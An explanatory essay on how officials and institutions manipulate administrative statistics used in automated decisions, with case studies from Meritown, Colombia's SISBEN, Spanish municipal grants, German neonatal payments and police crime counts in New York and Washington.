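# Manipulation of administrative statistics that feed automated decisions

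## Why a reporter would bend a figure that a rule acts on

In November 2021 the staff of a local committee in northern China used a phone app to delete the rubbish from a photograph of a village dump. They uploaded the edited picture to the city government as proof that volunteers had cleaned the place up.

The number of volunteer events such a committee holds is an *administrative statistic*, a figure that an agency produces in the course of its own work. Counts of recorded crimes and of patients on a waiting list are others. The people who collect an independent survey, by contrast, have no stake in the result. A *reporter* is the agency or official who supplies the figure and who gains or loses by how others use it. The story of the photograph comes from *The State's Politics of "Fake Data"* (Liu and boyd, 2026), which draws on ten months that Liu spent beside such officials in a city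 the paper calls Meritown. The city's government claimed more than 3,000 volunteer events a month.

A *decision rule* is whatever turns the figure into a decision. These rules differ in how much they leave to people, and the loosest kind is a manager's target. British police forces have long worked under such targets. When the police inspectorate surveyed staff about crime recording, 21% of the 17,000 respondents said they had felt pressure to misrecord crimes in the previous six months, and 61% said they had felt none, according to the World Bank's *Government by numbers* (2014). The respondents were self-selected, and nobody knows how many of those under pressure misrecorded crimes.

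Illinois came to exempt a nonprofit hospital from property tax only if the charity care it reported cost more than the tax the state gave up, as Weisbrod (2025) explains in *Why Strong Rewards in Government and Nonprofit Programs Don't Work*. One hospital, Provena Covenant, had reported $831,724 in charity care for 2002 against a tax bill of nearly $1.1 million, and it lost the exemption. The comparison was automatic, but each hospital had wide discretion over how to calculate its own charity care.

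The third kind of rule is a trained model, which has learned from past cases how much weight to give each figure. An official often still signs the decision. An *AI advisory system* is a trained model, including a language model, whose output informs an official decision but is not legally the decision.

Automation means the reporter has to satisfy a formula instead of a supervisor. A township official in Meritown once came to check an event that was supposedly in progress and found the volunteers gone. She let it pass and told the committee to "fake something that is more convincing". Her own superiors also wanted impressive totals. A fixed formula removes the colluding supervisor, but she was also the only person in a position to notice the smeared patch in a photograph where rubbish had been edited out. Secure storage would not have helped, because the doctored photograph arrived exactly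 as the committee sent it. The photograph lacked *input integrity*, the property that data reaching a decision rule are true and complete as well as unaltered since entry.

### Four ways to move a figure

*Falsification* means entering a figure or record that the reporter knows is false. One form is known by the old US census term "curbstoning", after census-takers who supposedly sat on the kerb and invented households instead of knocking on doors.

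*Reclassification* moves a real case into a category that the decision rule does not count, or counts differently. In 2015 NATO's guideline was that each member should spend 2 per cent of its gross domestic product on defence. For that year the UK newly counted war pensions, the pensions of retired civilian staff and its contributions to UN peacekeeping, which helped it reach 2 per cent. All of these items were within NATO's guidelines. Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, compare such moves to tax avoidance rather than tax evasion. They also found that when the Treasury drew new spending categories to stop these moves, it kept creating new boundaries that money could be moved across.

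*Selection* changes who or what the reporter counts. Kenya used to rank schools by average examination results, and some private schools taught their weak pupils, took the fees, and then entered those pupils for the examination at a satellite school. (The account comes from Sylvester Obong'o, who posted it as a reader's comment under the World Bank article, so it is one observer's word.)

In a *real response*, the reporter changes what it does in order to change the figure. The American psychologist Donald Campbell, in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), cited an employment office that rated its staff by the number of cases they handled. The staff held quick interviews that placed people badly, but the count was accurate because the interviews did take place. A real response can also be exactly what the rule-maker hoped for, as it would have been if the Meritown committee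 had sent volunteers to clear the dump.

Bending a figure is hard to distinguish from honest judgement, and much of Liu and boyd's study concerns this difficulty. Most of the volunteer events that Meritown recorded did take place. The city required more than 15 participants and more than 90 minutes, but few events met either requirement, so officials exaggerated the records. They added passers-by, committee staff and sometimes Liu himself to the group photographs. In June 2021 provincial inspectors asked for sign-in sheets that the city had never required, and officials spent weeks forging signatures for events that had really happened.

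Staff at the US Census Bureau, where boyd did four years of fieldwork on the 2020 count, routinely alter records. If a form lists a three-year-old as the parent of a 37-year-old, processors swap the two without asking the household. If nobody can collect data on a household, the bureau fills in a probable answer from other sources, a procedure called imputation. Utah sued to stop imputation after the 2000 census and lost. A senior demographer at the bureau had pointed out that leaving the household blank means imputing zero people, which produces a known undercount.

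Liu and boyd conclude that fakeness depends on who is looking at a record and what the record is for, and is not a property of the record itself. That fairly describes how officials talk, but it is hard to use where a figure decides who gets money. The swapped parent differs from the deleted rubbish in two ways. The processor gains nothing by the correction, and so is not a reporter in the sense above. The bureau also publishes its error rates, whereas the committee needed its inspectors not to look closely. Some cases are still awkward. One census-taker met people who insisted they were Puerto Rican and neither white nor Hispanic, and she entered them as white and Hispanic because the software required an answer. She knew it was not what they had told her, and she had no stake in it.

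### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Two statements from the 1970s express the general worry. One is Campbell's, which he presented at a conference in Hungary in 1974 and published two years later. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

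Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. His best anecdote compares votes and census returns in Chicago. People in the region trusted the census more than the vote, even though voting had elaborate precautions and the census had hardly any. He thought they were right, because votes decided jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made almost no use of the census. The anecdote compares reputations, so it proves little about actual error, but it suggests that the stakes attached to a figure can matter more than the safeguards around it.

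The economist Charles Goodhart stated the other law, now called Goodhart's law, in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), which he first wrote for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies the paper as the law's first appearance. It discusses the problems that followed when the UK authorities changed their approach to monetary management in 1971. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) quotes the original wording, which says that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997.

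Goodhart's sentence concerns a correlation, which can fail even when every number in it is true. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, so an admissions office might use it in a model. Parents who learn this can fill an attic with unread books. The count is still accurate, but it no longer predicts how well the child will do. Campbell's law covers this case and also false reporting, such as parents claiming to own books when they have none.

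### One reporter's choice

A simple model can predict how much a reporter will exaggerate, which neither law does. Suppose a reporter with true value *t* reports *t + m*, where *m* is the manipulation. Each unit reported brings a gain of *b*, and manipulation imposes a burden of (*k*/2)*m*². The burden represents whatever makes a false figure hard to produce, such as scruples, the labour of keeping the paperwork consistent, and colleagues who might talk. Because *m* is squared, the first false unit adds little burden and each further one adds more, which fits settings where small exaggerations pass for judgement. One more false unit adds a burden of about *km*, so the reporter stops where *km = b*, which gives *m = b/k*.

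In that answer, how far a reporter exaggerates depends on the reward and on how easy it is to exaggerate, not on how well the reporter is really doing.

Suppose *b* is 10 for two reporters, A and B. A has a true value of 50 and finds manipulation easy (*k* = 2), while B has a true value of 52 and finds it harder (*k* = 5). A adds 5 and B adds 2, so they report 55 and 54, and the worse performer ranks first. Now suppose that inspections put an expected penalty of 6 on every false unit, meaning the chance of discovery multiplied by the fine. The net gain from a false unit falls from 10 to 4, so A adds 2 and B adds 0.8. They report 52 and 52.8, which puts B ahead again, though both figures are still false.

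| Gain per unit reported | Expected penalty per false unit | A reports (truly 50) | B reports (truly 52) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 55 | 54 | A |
| 10 | 6 | 52 | 52.8 | B |
| 10 | 2.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 | A |
| 20 | 0 | 60 | 56 | A |

With these numbers, the penalty must exceed 3⅓ to correct the ranking, and a modest drop in inspections is enough to push it below that. The township official in Meritown told her committee that she had persuaded the inspectors to visit two committees a month instead of five. If the penalty of 6 was based on five visits, cutting them to two would reduce it in proportion to 2.4, and A would rank ahead again, as the third row of the table shows.

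Many rules give no reward for each extra unit, only for reaching a *threshold*, a value at which the decision changes abruptly. Examples are a pass mark, an eligibility score and the tax bill of an Illinois hospital. Suppose anyone who reports at least 59 wins a prize of 100, and every reporter has a *k* of 2, so that moving a figure by *m* costs *m*². A reporter will then accept a cost of up to 100, which is enough to move a figure by 10 points. Those whose true values lie between 49 and 59 all report exactly 59, because going higher costs more and brings nothing. This leaves a gap in the reported values below 59 and a pile at 59. Such an unnatural pile just on the favourable side of a threshold is called *bunching*.

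Real reporters differ in *k*, so the range below the line thins out but doesn't empty. Reporter A, at 50, needs nine points, adds them at a cost of 81 and gets the prize. Reporter B, at 52, needs only seven, but with a *k* of 5 they would cost 122.5, so B leaves the figure at 52 and gets nothing.

### What happens when the rule-maker answers back

The discussion so far has treated the rule as fixed, but computer scientists who study *strategic classification* let the rule-maker anticipate manipulation. In Hardt and colleagues' game, a player called Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects inputs. A second player, Contestant, sees the rule and may alter the input at a cost. Jury scores when its decision is correct for the original input. Contestant receives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so turning a rejection into an acceptance gains 2, and Contestant does so whenever the alteration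 costs less than 2. The earlier example with a prize of 100 uses the same calculation with larger numbers.

Jury moves first and knows the reporters' costs, so it can set the mark to allow for the alterations it expects. If all reporters had a *k* of 2 and Jury wanted to accept those truly at 59 or above, it would set the mark at 69, because no reporter would find it worthwhile to raise its figure by more than 10 points. The decisions would come out right, but a reporter who truthfully reported 65 would get nothing. A health ministry could hardly run a scheme that works only if the deserving hospitals lie. The scheme also fails once reporters differ. A reporter with a *k* of 5 would raise its figure by at most 6.3 points, so it would need a true value of nearly 63 to reach the mark.

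Hardt and colleagues see little value in hiding the rule instead, because details leak and outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. They give an efficient method for finding a near-optimal public rule when the cost function is separable, which roughly means that each state has a value and the cost of moving between states is the difference in their values. For general cost functions, they prove that even finding a good approximation is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still defines the problem through the same game.

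The economists Frankel and Kartik focus on differences between reporters, using a model with the same quadratic cost. Their "gaming ability" corresponds to 1/*k*. If all reporters have the same gaming ability, they all inflate by the same amount, and a rule-maker who knows the amount can subtract it. If A and B had both had a *k* of 2, they would have reported 55 and 57, in the right order and the right distance apart. Information is lost only when ability varies, because a high figure may then come from a good reporter or from a skilled manipulator.

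Raising the stakes makes this worse. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that stronger incentives lead reporters to reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their true values. In the last row of the table, for example, doubling the gain widens A's false lead from one point to four.

Frankel and Kartik work out how much weight a rule should give such a figure in an example where true values and gaming ability vary equally and independently of each other. A rule-maker who calibrates on data from before anyone had a reason to manipulate gives the figure its full weight of 1. As reporters respond and the rule-maker recalibrates in turn, the weight can settle at 0.68, where the rule fits the data reported under it. The best weight is lower still, at 0.59, because a slight cut below 0.68 barely worsens the fit but noticeably reduces manipulation, which makes the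 figure more informative.

By their formula, the average squared error is 1 under the naive rule, even after the rule-maker subtracts the average inflation. That is no better than ignoring the figures and treating everyone alike. The error falls to about 0.32 at a weight of 0.68, and to about 0.29 at 0.59. In this example, then, ordinary recalibration achieves most of the reduction in error. Lowering the weight further to 0.59 adds little and takes discipline, because the data that come in at that weight would justify 0.74, and any competent analyst would recommend raising it.

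The model counts every response as waste, as Frankel and Kartik say themselves, and this limits how well it applies to public services. The assumption fits a forged record well enough but fits a real response much less well, since a hospital that treats more patients to improve its figure has still treated them.

### How manipulation comes to light

The easiest way to detect manipulation is to look for bunching, which requires only the reported figures and the threshold. This test would have missed A and B in the first version of the model, because both inflated their figures smoothly and produced no bunching. Bunching can also have innocent causes. In every US census from 1880 to 1950, too many people gave ages ending in 0 or 5, though they had nothing to gain by it, and the bureau smoothed the published tables. Bunching is good evidence of manipulation when it falls on the favourable side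 of a threshold, and better evidence if it appeared only after reporters learned where the threshold was.

Other statistical signs of manipulation can mislead in the same way. Economists have used the gap between a government's deficit and the growth of its debt as a sign of creative accounting. In the UK that gap averaged close to zero over fifteen years, yet Hood and Piotrowska note that by 2016–17 up to £33 billion of liabilities under private finance contracts lay outside the national accounts measure of debt. The gap jumped around 2008 because the government was openly buying shares in failing banks. Aragão and Linsi (2022), in *Many shades of wrong*, add that studies of this type have established that governments manipulate economic statistics but have paid less attention to how they do it.

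Investigators can find out how a figure was manipulated by re-checking individual cases, as the Census Bureau does when it sends staff to collect doubtful answers a second time. They can identify the false entry and sometimes the person who made it. This is expensive, so the bureau does it sparingly. Re-checking works best against falsification. A reclassified case will often pass a check because the case is real and its category is arguable, and if a police officer never wrote down a complaint, there is no record to check.

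It matters a great deal who checks the figures, because outsiders can catch manipulation but can also misread what they find. Around 1970, a school programme in Texarkana paid contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to the actual questions, and an outside evaluator discovered it. In April 2025, the US Department of Government Efficiency announced that people over 115 years old, and others not yet born, were claiming unemployment benefit. The entries were dummy records that state agencies had deliberately given impossible birth dates as part of their work against fraud.

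An *independent measure* is a second measurement of the same thing that the reporter cannot influence, such as a household survey of crime victims to compare with the police count. It can expose falsification, reclassification and selection, because none of them changes the second figure. It seldom shows who was responsible, and part of any gap between the two figures will come from differences in definition. The second measure may also not stay independent. If an official starts to pay out money based on it, somebody has a reason to distort it too. According to Campbell, people in Chicago trusted the census because so little had ever depended on it.

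## What happened when officials learned the formula: poverty scores, population counts and payment by results

In the 1990s Colombia ran what amounted to an experiment on its own officials. From 1994 its municipalities interviewed poor families, and a computer program turned the answers into a score that decided who could have subsidised health insurance. For the first few years the officials in charge of the interviews had no official account of how an answer became points. Some time after July 1997 the National Planning Agency gave them one, in a training presentation that it also handed out as a pamphlet. (They had been running the program all along, so a patient clerk could have worked some of it out already.)

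### A poverty score with a line at 47

Colombians call the scheme SISBEN, its Spanish acronym. Central government wrote the questionnaire and the program, while municipalities decided when to run the survey, sent out the interviewers and typed in the answers. Scores ran from 0 for the poorest to 100, based on about 24 questions on schooling, work, housing, utilities, and the household's size and income. Camacho and Conover (2010) print the full table of points in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*. Dirt floors and river water scored 0, while a cement floor scored 3.7 and a mains water connection 7.3. The largest item was income, which gave 13.7 points to a family with more than four times the minimum wage per head.

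An urban family qualified automatically if it scored 47 or less. Nobody could make an exception for a family that scored 48, so the only room for discretion was in the answers used to calculate the score, which the municipality reported. The municipality received no money for low scores, but its politicians could gain grateful voters.

Camacho and Conover had records for about 18 million urban residents interviewed between 1994 and 2003. They measured how much the share of people at each score dropped as scores crossed 47. Until 1997 the drop was less than a tenth of a percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. It was 0.87 points in 1998 and had reached 1.68 by 2001.

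Most of the cheats must have altered the recorded answers rather than typing in a false score. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from those answers, the results usually matched the scores on file, and their distribution also dropped abruptly at 47. The manipulation was cruder in a few places. Four municipalities recorded whole-number scores that the formula could not produce, and eight gave 14,354 families a score of zero, which was almost impossible.

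Some interviews were plainly falsified. One municipality supposedly interviewed about 45,000 people in different neighbourhoods in a single day. All of them had the same score of 31 and the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor had signed for them all. A nationwide search for repeated sets of answers found around 415,000 people. Of these, 97% were below the line, compared with only half the respondents to a 1993 national survey, and 91% of the suspicious interviews took place after 1997.

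Camacho and Conover still had to rule out causes other than manipulation. A recession in 1999 shrank the economy by 4.2% and must have made more families poor, but a drop caused by the recession would also have appeared in ordinary household surveys, whose respondents had nothing to gain from their answers. Camacho and Conover applied the official formula to surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003 and found no drop at 47 in any of them. The formula itself did not cause the drop either, because the number of possible combinations of answers, about 16 billion in all, does not fall suddenly at that score. Municipalities might also have become better at finding the poor, but the number of interviews in poorer and less poor neighbourhoods stayed fairly steady, and better targeting would shift the whole distribution towards lower scores without creating a sharp drop at one value.

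Evidence of manipulation is seldom much stronger than this, but the evidence on why it began in 1998 is weaker because two things changed at about the same time. In the early years, many Colombians believed that anyone interviewed would qualify. They gradually learned that only a low score counted, which gave politicians more reason to supply low scores, and politicians learned from the pamphlet how to produce them. In the earlier model, the gain *b* rose while the difficulty *k* fell, and the national figures cannot separate their effects.

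### Interviews before elections, then lower scores

While people still thought an interview was enough, officials could do them a favour simply by interviewing them. The number of interviews rose sharply around the mayoral elections of 1994 and 1997, most noticeably before the second. There were no obvious spikes after 1998. Camacho and Conover regard the early behaviour as strategic but not necessarily corrupt, since the timing of an interview does not change how poor a family is.

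They explain the switch with a model of a mayor who can win votes in two ways. The mayor can conduct a fraction *n* of all interviews just before the election, at a cost of (*η*/2)*n*², or lower the scores of a fraction *p* of the people above the line, at a cost of (*c*/2)*p*². Let *F* be the share of people whose true scores are at or below the line. The mayor's best choices then satisfy

*p*/*n* = (*η*/*c*) × (1 − *F*)/*F*.

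In the 1993 survey, *F* was about a half, so the last term is about 1, leaving *η*/*c*. The cost of cheating, *c*, corresponds to *k* in the case of a single reporter. Once officials know which answers to change, *c* falls and the mayor shifts from interviewing towards cheating.

The same model predicts more cheating where an extra vote is worth more. Camacho and Conover used the winner's margin in the previous mayoral race to measure how competitive each race was. When competitiveness was one standard deviation higher, the drop at 47 in the six months before an election was larger by 0.18 of a standard deviation. They found no significant link in the six months before that, or in the same months a year earlier. This evidence is tentative, because the main result rests on only 132 observations and the estimate for the year before (0.07) is too imprecise to differ clearly from 0.18. Local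 scrutiny seems to have helped only slightly. In the appendix to Camacho and Conover's published article, drops were smaller in municipalities with more community organisations or newspaper readers, but the difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

Camacho and Conover estimate, in what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that officials changed the scores of about three million people over the decade, in a country of roughly 40 million. That is equal to a third of the number who should have qualified according to the household surveys, and it cost about 7% of the health and social security budget. It is less clear whether all of that money was wasted. In the 1993 survey, adults who scored exactly 47 had on average less than five years of schooling, and people at that score lived on about 15% of the minimum wage per head. Many of those whose scores officials lowered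 may therefore have been nearly as poor as the people who already qualified. But if politicians chose them for their votes, poorer people who were less useful to the politicians may have gone without benefits.

Colombia started again in 2003 with a new questionnaire and a secret formula, and it restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. Camacho and Conover cite later work by Bottia and colleagues, which found that individuals still manipulated this second version. Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital rights group, says that more recent versions use more data to profile people.

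### Towns just over 5,000 and babies just under 1,500 grams

Spanish mayors always knew the formula for their main grant from central government, because a 1988 law governed it. Until 1998 the government divided the money using census population figures. It then switched to the registers of residents that municipalities keep themselves, partly because mayors had complained that the census was out of date.

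The grant depends mostly on population, and larger municipalities receive more per resident. Each resident counts as 1 in a municipality of up to 5,000 people and as 1.17 in a larger one, and the higher weight applies to every resident. The weight rises again at 20,000 and 50,000. In 2005 the grant was 96 euros per resident below the first threshold and 113 above it, so a town of 4,990 could gain about 85,000 euros a year by reporting eleven more people.

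In *‘Ghost citizens’*, Foremny, Jofre-Monseny and Solé-Ollé (2017) examined municipalities' official populations from 1998 to 2011. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of municipalities of each size, leaving out sizes near the threshold of 5,000 people, and compared it with the actual numbers. Counting each town once per year, there were 362 more towns than expected just above the threshold and 362 fewer below it. About a tenth of the towns that should have had between 3,850 and 5,000 people were recorded above 5,000. Towns in that range over-counted by an average of 62 people, including those that added nobody, but a few seem to have added more than a thousand.

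Real population growth does not explain the excess of Spanish towns reporting just over 5,000 residents. The 2001 census, for which central government visited every household, shows no such excess, and neither does the 2011 census. Towns near the threshold also built housing no faster than others. The excess fell from 155 town-years in 1998–2005 to 35 in 2006–2011, after the national statistics office began requiring many immigrants to renew their registration or be removed from the register. Mayors can reach a threshold honestly by building houses and attracting families. Foremny and colleagues point to Belgium, where other researchers found faster housing growth as towns approached a similar threshold and no sign of over-reporting.

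At 5,000 residents, a town gets a larger council and other changes along with the change in its grant. But at 10,000 the council grows by even more while the grant per head stays the same, and towns don't cluster there. I find only one real gap in the design.

There are no figures from before 1998 to show when the bunching began, so the censuses have to serve as the comparison.

Municipalities mostly manipulated the count by choosing whom to register. They kept immigrants on the register after they had gone home, and signed up second-home owners who lived there only part of the year. Over-counting was greater in towns with more immigrants and smaller in towns where more people voted. Some cases were outright falsification. In Santa Cruz de Tenerife, the statistics office found nearly 15,000 registered residents, about 7% of the city, who showed no sign of living there, and many had false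 identity documents. A comparison with the interior ministry's identity records exposed them, but a test for bunching around 5,000 residents would not have, because the city is far larger than that.

Foremny and colleagues extend their estimate to all municipalities and calculate that about 40 million euros a year was misdirected, under 2% of the grant. The damage was far smaller than in Colombia, perhaps because the statistics office could lower a suspicious count, whereas Colombian municipalities processed their own interviews.

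Since 2003 German hospitals have received a flat sum for each newborn in their care. The sum depends partly on birth weight and is higher below certain thresholds, because lighter babies need longer treatment. In 2008 hospitals recorded 742 babies between 1,480 and 1,499 grams and only 65 between 1,500 and 1,519. If the true weights were spread evenly, staff recorded roughly five in six of the babies just over the 1,500-gram threshold as being under it. That overstates the share a little, since some of the babies they moved will have weighed more than 1,519 grams.

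Jürges and Köberlein (2015), in *What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology?*, estimate that staff recorded 12,133 babies in too low a class between 2003 and 2010, which brought hospitals an extra 114 million euros. The annual number rose from 562 to 2,012.

| Threshold (grams) | Extra payment just below it, 2010 (euros) | Babies moved below it, 2003–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 463 | 250 |
| 750 | 16,080 | 665 |
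| 875 | 17,555 | 114 |
| 1,000 | 11,910 | 1,941 |
| 1,250 | 6,870 | 1,160 |
| 1,500 | 13,357 | 3,908 |
| 2,000 | 9,768 | 3,051 |
| 2,500 | 2,972 | 1,044 |

The payments are averages for babies who survived without surgery. The largest reward is at the 875-gram threshold, but staff moved very few babies across it. Fewer babies are born at such low weights, but staff made almost six times as many false entries at the 750-gram threshold. Jürges and Köberlein suggest that 875 is the hardest number to remember. A published formula may affect only the people who remember it when they weigh a baby.

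Two comparisons count against the main rival explanation, which is that weighing improved. Midwives used to round to the nearest 50 or 100 grams, which put many babies exactly on a threshold and therefore in the class above it, and digital scales would have reduced that. But better weighing should also have changed the recorded weights around 1,100 and 1,700 grams, where the payment stays the same, and they did not change. The recorded weights of stillborn babies, for whose care hospitals receive no payment, did not shift either. These comparisons make the German study at least as convincing as the Spanish one. Some weights were already being shifted below 1,000 and 1,500 grams before 2003, possibly because hospitals wanted better survival statistics, and payment made the practice more common.

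The falsification is visible only in the totals. No auditor could have proved any single case, because newborns lose about a tenth of their weight in the first few days, which makes it impossible to check the original reading later.

Staff were also less likely to lower the recorded weight of a baby with poor chances of survival, and more likely to lower that of a baby who would probably need expensive care. Jürges and Köberlein attribute the second pattern to conscience, since a false weight is easier to excuse when it brings the payment closer to the cost. Money alone could explain the first, because a hospital received only about 3,000 euros for a baby who died within days, whatever it weighed. Reif, Wichert and Wuppermann found that babies recorded below a threshold did not receive different care, so the extra money affected the recorded weights but not the treatment. Elsewhere in the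 same payment system, hospitals had an incentive to change the treatment itself. Keeping some babies on a ventilator for 121 hours instead of 120 could add about 20,000 euros, and longer ventilation raises the risk of infection. Jürges and Köberlein had no data to test whether hospitals did this.

### Pupils and vaccinations paid for by the head

When schools receive the same sum for every pupil, there is no threshold around which enrolment figures would cluster, so only an independent measure will reveal inflated enrolment. In *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, Sandefur and Glassman (2014) compared official figures from African countries with household surveys.

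Kenya abolished fees in government primary schools in 2003 and began funding them through central grants for each pupil. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the education ministry's enrolment rate then jumped, while surveys showed no increase. Its post *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong* compares official enrolment with 46 surveys from 21 countries. The two differed by 2.4 percentage points before countries abolished fees, and the gap grew by about 10 percentage points afterwards.

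In 2000 GAVI, an international alliance that funds vaccines for poor countries, offered governments a fixed payment for each additional child immunised against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, based on the governments' own reports. Sandefur and Glassman estimate that the offer led 41 African countries to overstate their coverage by 5%.

They distinguish between the two cases, which matters to anyone trying to correct the figures. Governments misreported vaccination figures to donors, whereas schools misled their own ministries about enrolment, and the ministries could then pass on an inflated total in good faith. In both cases payment followed the reported number automatically, and the person who signed for the national figure was not necessarily the one who had distorted it.

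The gap grew after the money arrived, which counts against poor record-keeping as the explanation, since a steady weakness in the records would have produced the same gap before and after. The absence of a similar bias in enrolment data from outside Africa also counts against poor record-keeping. The comparison does less to rule out other effects of free schooling. If children enrolled when fees ended and soon stopped attending, a school's roll could have been accurate on the day it was recorded and still exceeded a later survey. A national gap also cannot show whether head teachers invented pupils, which would be falsification, or kept drop-outs on the roll, which would be selection.

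GAVI's payment scheme had ended by 2014. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* (2014) describes its replacement's rules, under which countries had to meet both their performance goals and stronger requirements for checking their vaccination figures.

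## Crime reports reclassified in Washington and New York

Police managers in Washington and New York judged commanders against a target for the crime count, though no formula tied their pay to it. Senior officers questioned commanders about the count at meetings in front of their colleagues, and the Washington department also published it every day. Commanders who cheated did so mostly by reclassifying crime reports.

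### From a 911 call to a published count

Washington's Metropolitan Police Department had no document that traced a crime report from first entry to publication, a process in which someone can change the crime figures at every stage. City inspectors had to reconstruct this process for the D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026).

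| Stage | Who acts | How the published count can change |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency call | Dispatcher | Several crimes go under one complaint number |
| Report from the scene | Patrol officer, sometimes with a supervisor | The officer chooses a lesser offence |
| Review | Sergeant or lieutenant | The supervisor sends the report back for a different offence |
| After approval | Anyone with editing rights | The editor changes the offence without a second approval |
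| Publication | Police department | The count leaves out most types of offence |

In August 2025, a dispatcher caught an error at the first stage. A police supervisor had asked to put three calls under one complaint number, believing they were about the same event, but they were about separate burglaries. The dispatcher asked for clarification, and the police recorded all three burglaries. Staff told the inspectors that such cases were uncommon.

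Changes after approval were harder to notice because the records system did not alert the officer who wrote the report. Staff needed the editing function to correct entries for the FBI, so the department could not simply remove it. The system logged every edit, but nobody had the job of reading the logs.

The public count covers nine categories: homicide, sexual abuse, assault with a dangerous weapon, robbery, burglary, arson, motor vehicle theft, theft from a vehicle and other theft. If an incident involves several offences, the count includes only the most serious. The department also sends data to the FBI, which uses its own definitions and includes dozens of other offences. For 2025 the department reported 126 homicides and the FBI reported 116, and each figure was correct under its own agency's rules. A gap between the two counts is therefore weak evidence of manipulation.

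### CompStat and the evidence from New York

The New York City Police Department introduced CompStat in 1994. Precincts report their crimes every week, analysts compare the totals with the same period a year earlier, and senior officers question precinct commanders about any increase. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General lists the system's four principles: accurate and timely intelligence, rapid deployment, effective tactics, and follow-up that holds commanders accountable. Holding commanders accountable for increases in crime gives them a reason to report it less accurately. Washington began adopting parts of the system in 2002.

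New York's crime figures focus on seven serious felonies. One is grand larceny, which generally means theft of property worth more than $1,000. A commander can therefore remove a theft from the total by valuing the stolen goods at $950.

John Eterno, a former New York police captain, and the criminologist Eli Silverman studied how common such tricks were and describe their research in *The Crime Numbers Game* (2012). In 2008 they sent a questionnaire to about 1,200 retired officers who had held the rank of captain or above, and 491 replied. They asked how much pressure the officers had felt to bring down the figures for serious crime, whether they knew of crime reports changed because of CompStat, and how ethical the changes were. About half of those who had served under CompStat knew of such changes, and more than a hundred respondents considered them unethical. Some described colleagues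 who searched eBay for lower prices for stolen property.

The usual objection to the survey is that the retired commanders reported what they were aware of, not what they had done. A hundred of them might all have heard about the same few precincts, so their answers can't be used to calculate a rate of false reports. Those with a grievance may also have been more willing to reply. The survey is stronger evidence of pressure, because the respondents had felt it themselves.

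Stronger evidence came from Brooklyn's 81st Precinct. Officer Adrian Schoolcraft told internal affairs in 2008 and 2009 that he suspected colleagues of manipulating crime reports. In October 2010 the department brought internal charges against the precinct's former commander, two sergeants and two officers, according to Police Magazine (2010). The case against the sergeants and officers concerned a single robbery complaint. In a 2012 internal report, the department admitted that at least one precinct had systematically underreported crime, according to a later article in the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site.

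Raymond Kelly, then New York's police commissioner, asked a committee of former federal prosecutors to review how the department audited its figures. David Kelley and Sharon McCarthy delivered the committee's report in April 2013. The department's auditors had found few errors, but the committee thought the pattern of errors gave some support to claims that certain precincts downgraded crimes as a matter of practice. It also concluded that the errors could appreciably affect some published crime rates.

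In *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability* (2022), the political scientist Laurel Eckhouse studied police departments that adopted CompStat, looking for signs of manipulation in the number of rapes they declared "unfounded", meaning they decided no crime took place. Unfounded reports drop out of the crime total, but departments still report the number of them to the FBI, so a sudden rise after a department adopts CompStat would be suspicious. A high rate alone would prove little, because police were already declaring rapes unfounded long before CompStat, both when they wrongly disbelieved victims and when complaints really were false.

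### Charges outside Washington's daily count

In Washington a commander can lower the count by choosing a charge outside the nine categories, such as "taking property without right". In April 2018 a senior officer in the city's Fourth District asked a captain to find "a solution for the theft problem", as the senior officer later confirmed under oath. The captain's solution was to record thefts as taking property without right. A lieutenant who helped devise the plan acknowledged that they chose this charge because the daily crime report left it out. In March 2019 another captain asked officers by email to relabel minor thefts the same way.

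The Washington Free Beacon took these details from a lawsuit by Charlotte Djossou, a sergeant who had reported the practice to internal affairs. The two sides settled in August 2025. Evidence of motive is rarely this direct. This evidence dates from several years before Pamela Smith, whom later investigators blamed most, became chief of police.

The city council has since created more charges of this sort, including endangerment with a firearm, which covers recklessly firing a gun without hitting anybody. The daily count includes assault with a dangerous weapon but not endangerment.

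### Two reports from the same eight interviews

In May 2025 the department suspended Michael Pulliam, commander of the Third District, over changes to crime data. He denied the allegations. President Trump cited the case in August, when he took temporary control of the city's police and declared a crime emergency. Most of those who investigated the figures from then on had a stake in the result, because the case for the takeover would be stronger if the figures were false.

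Staff of the House Oversight Committee interviewed Pulliam and the seven serving district commanders that autumn. The committee's Republican majority published its account first, in *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), which referred to the commanders by letters. The commanders had to attend crime briefings in person twice a week and by video on three other days. Commander E remembered thinking "I swear I did not commit them" when made to go first and explain how about 13 robberies could have happened in the district in a single spree.

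Smith also required her staff to tell her about any crime that would affect the published figures before an officer classified it. Commander A described a shooting that hit nobody. The commander had reported it to superiors as an assault with a dangerous weapon, but an executive assistant chief replied that it was endangerment with a firearm, and officers recorded it that way. Commander B had found a report about a resident who came home to an open door and a missing television. An officer had classified it as unlawful entry and theft, which kept it out of the burglary figures.

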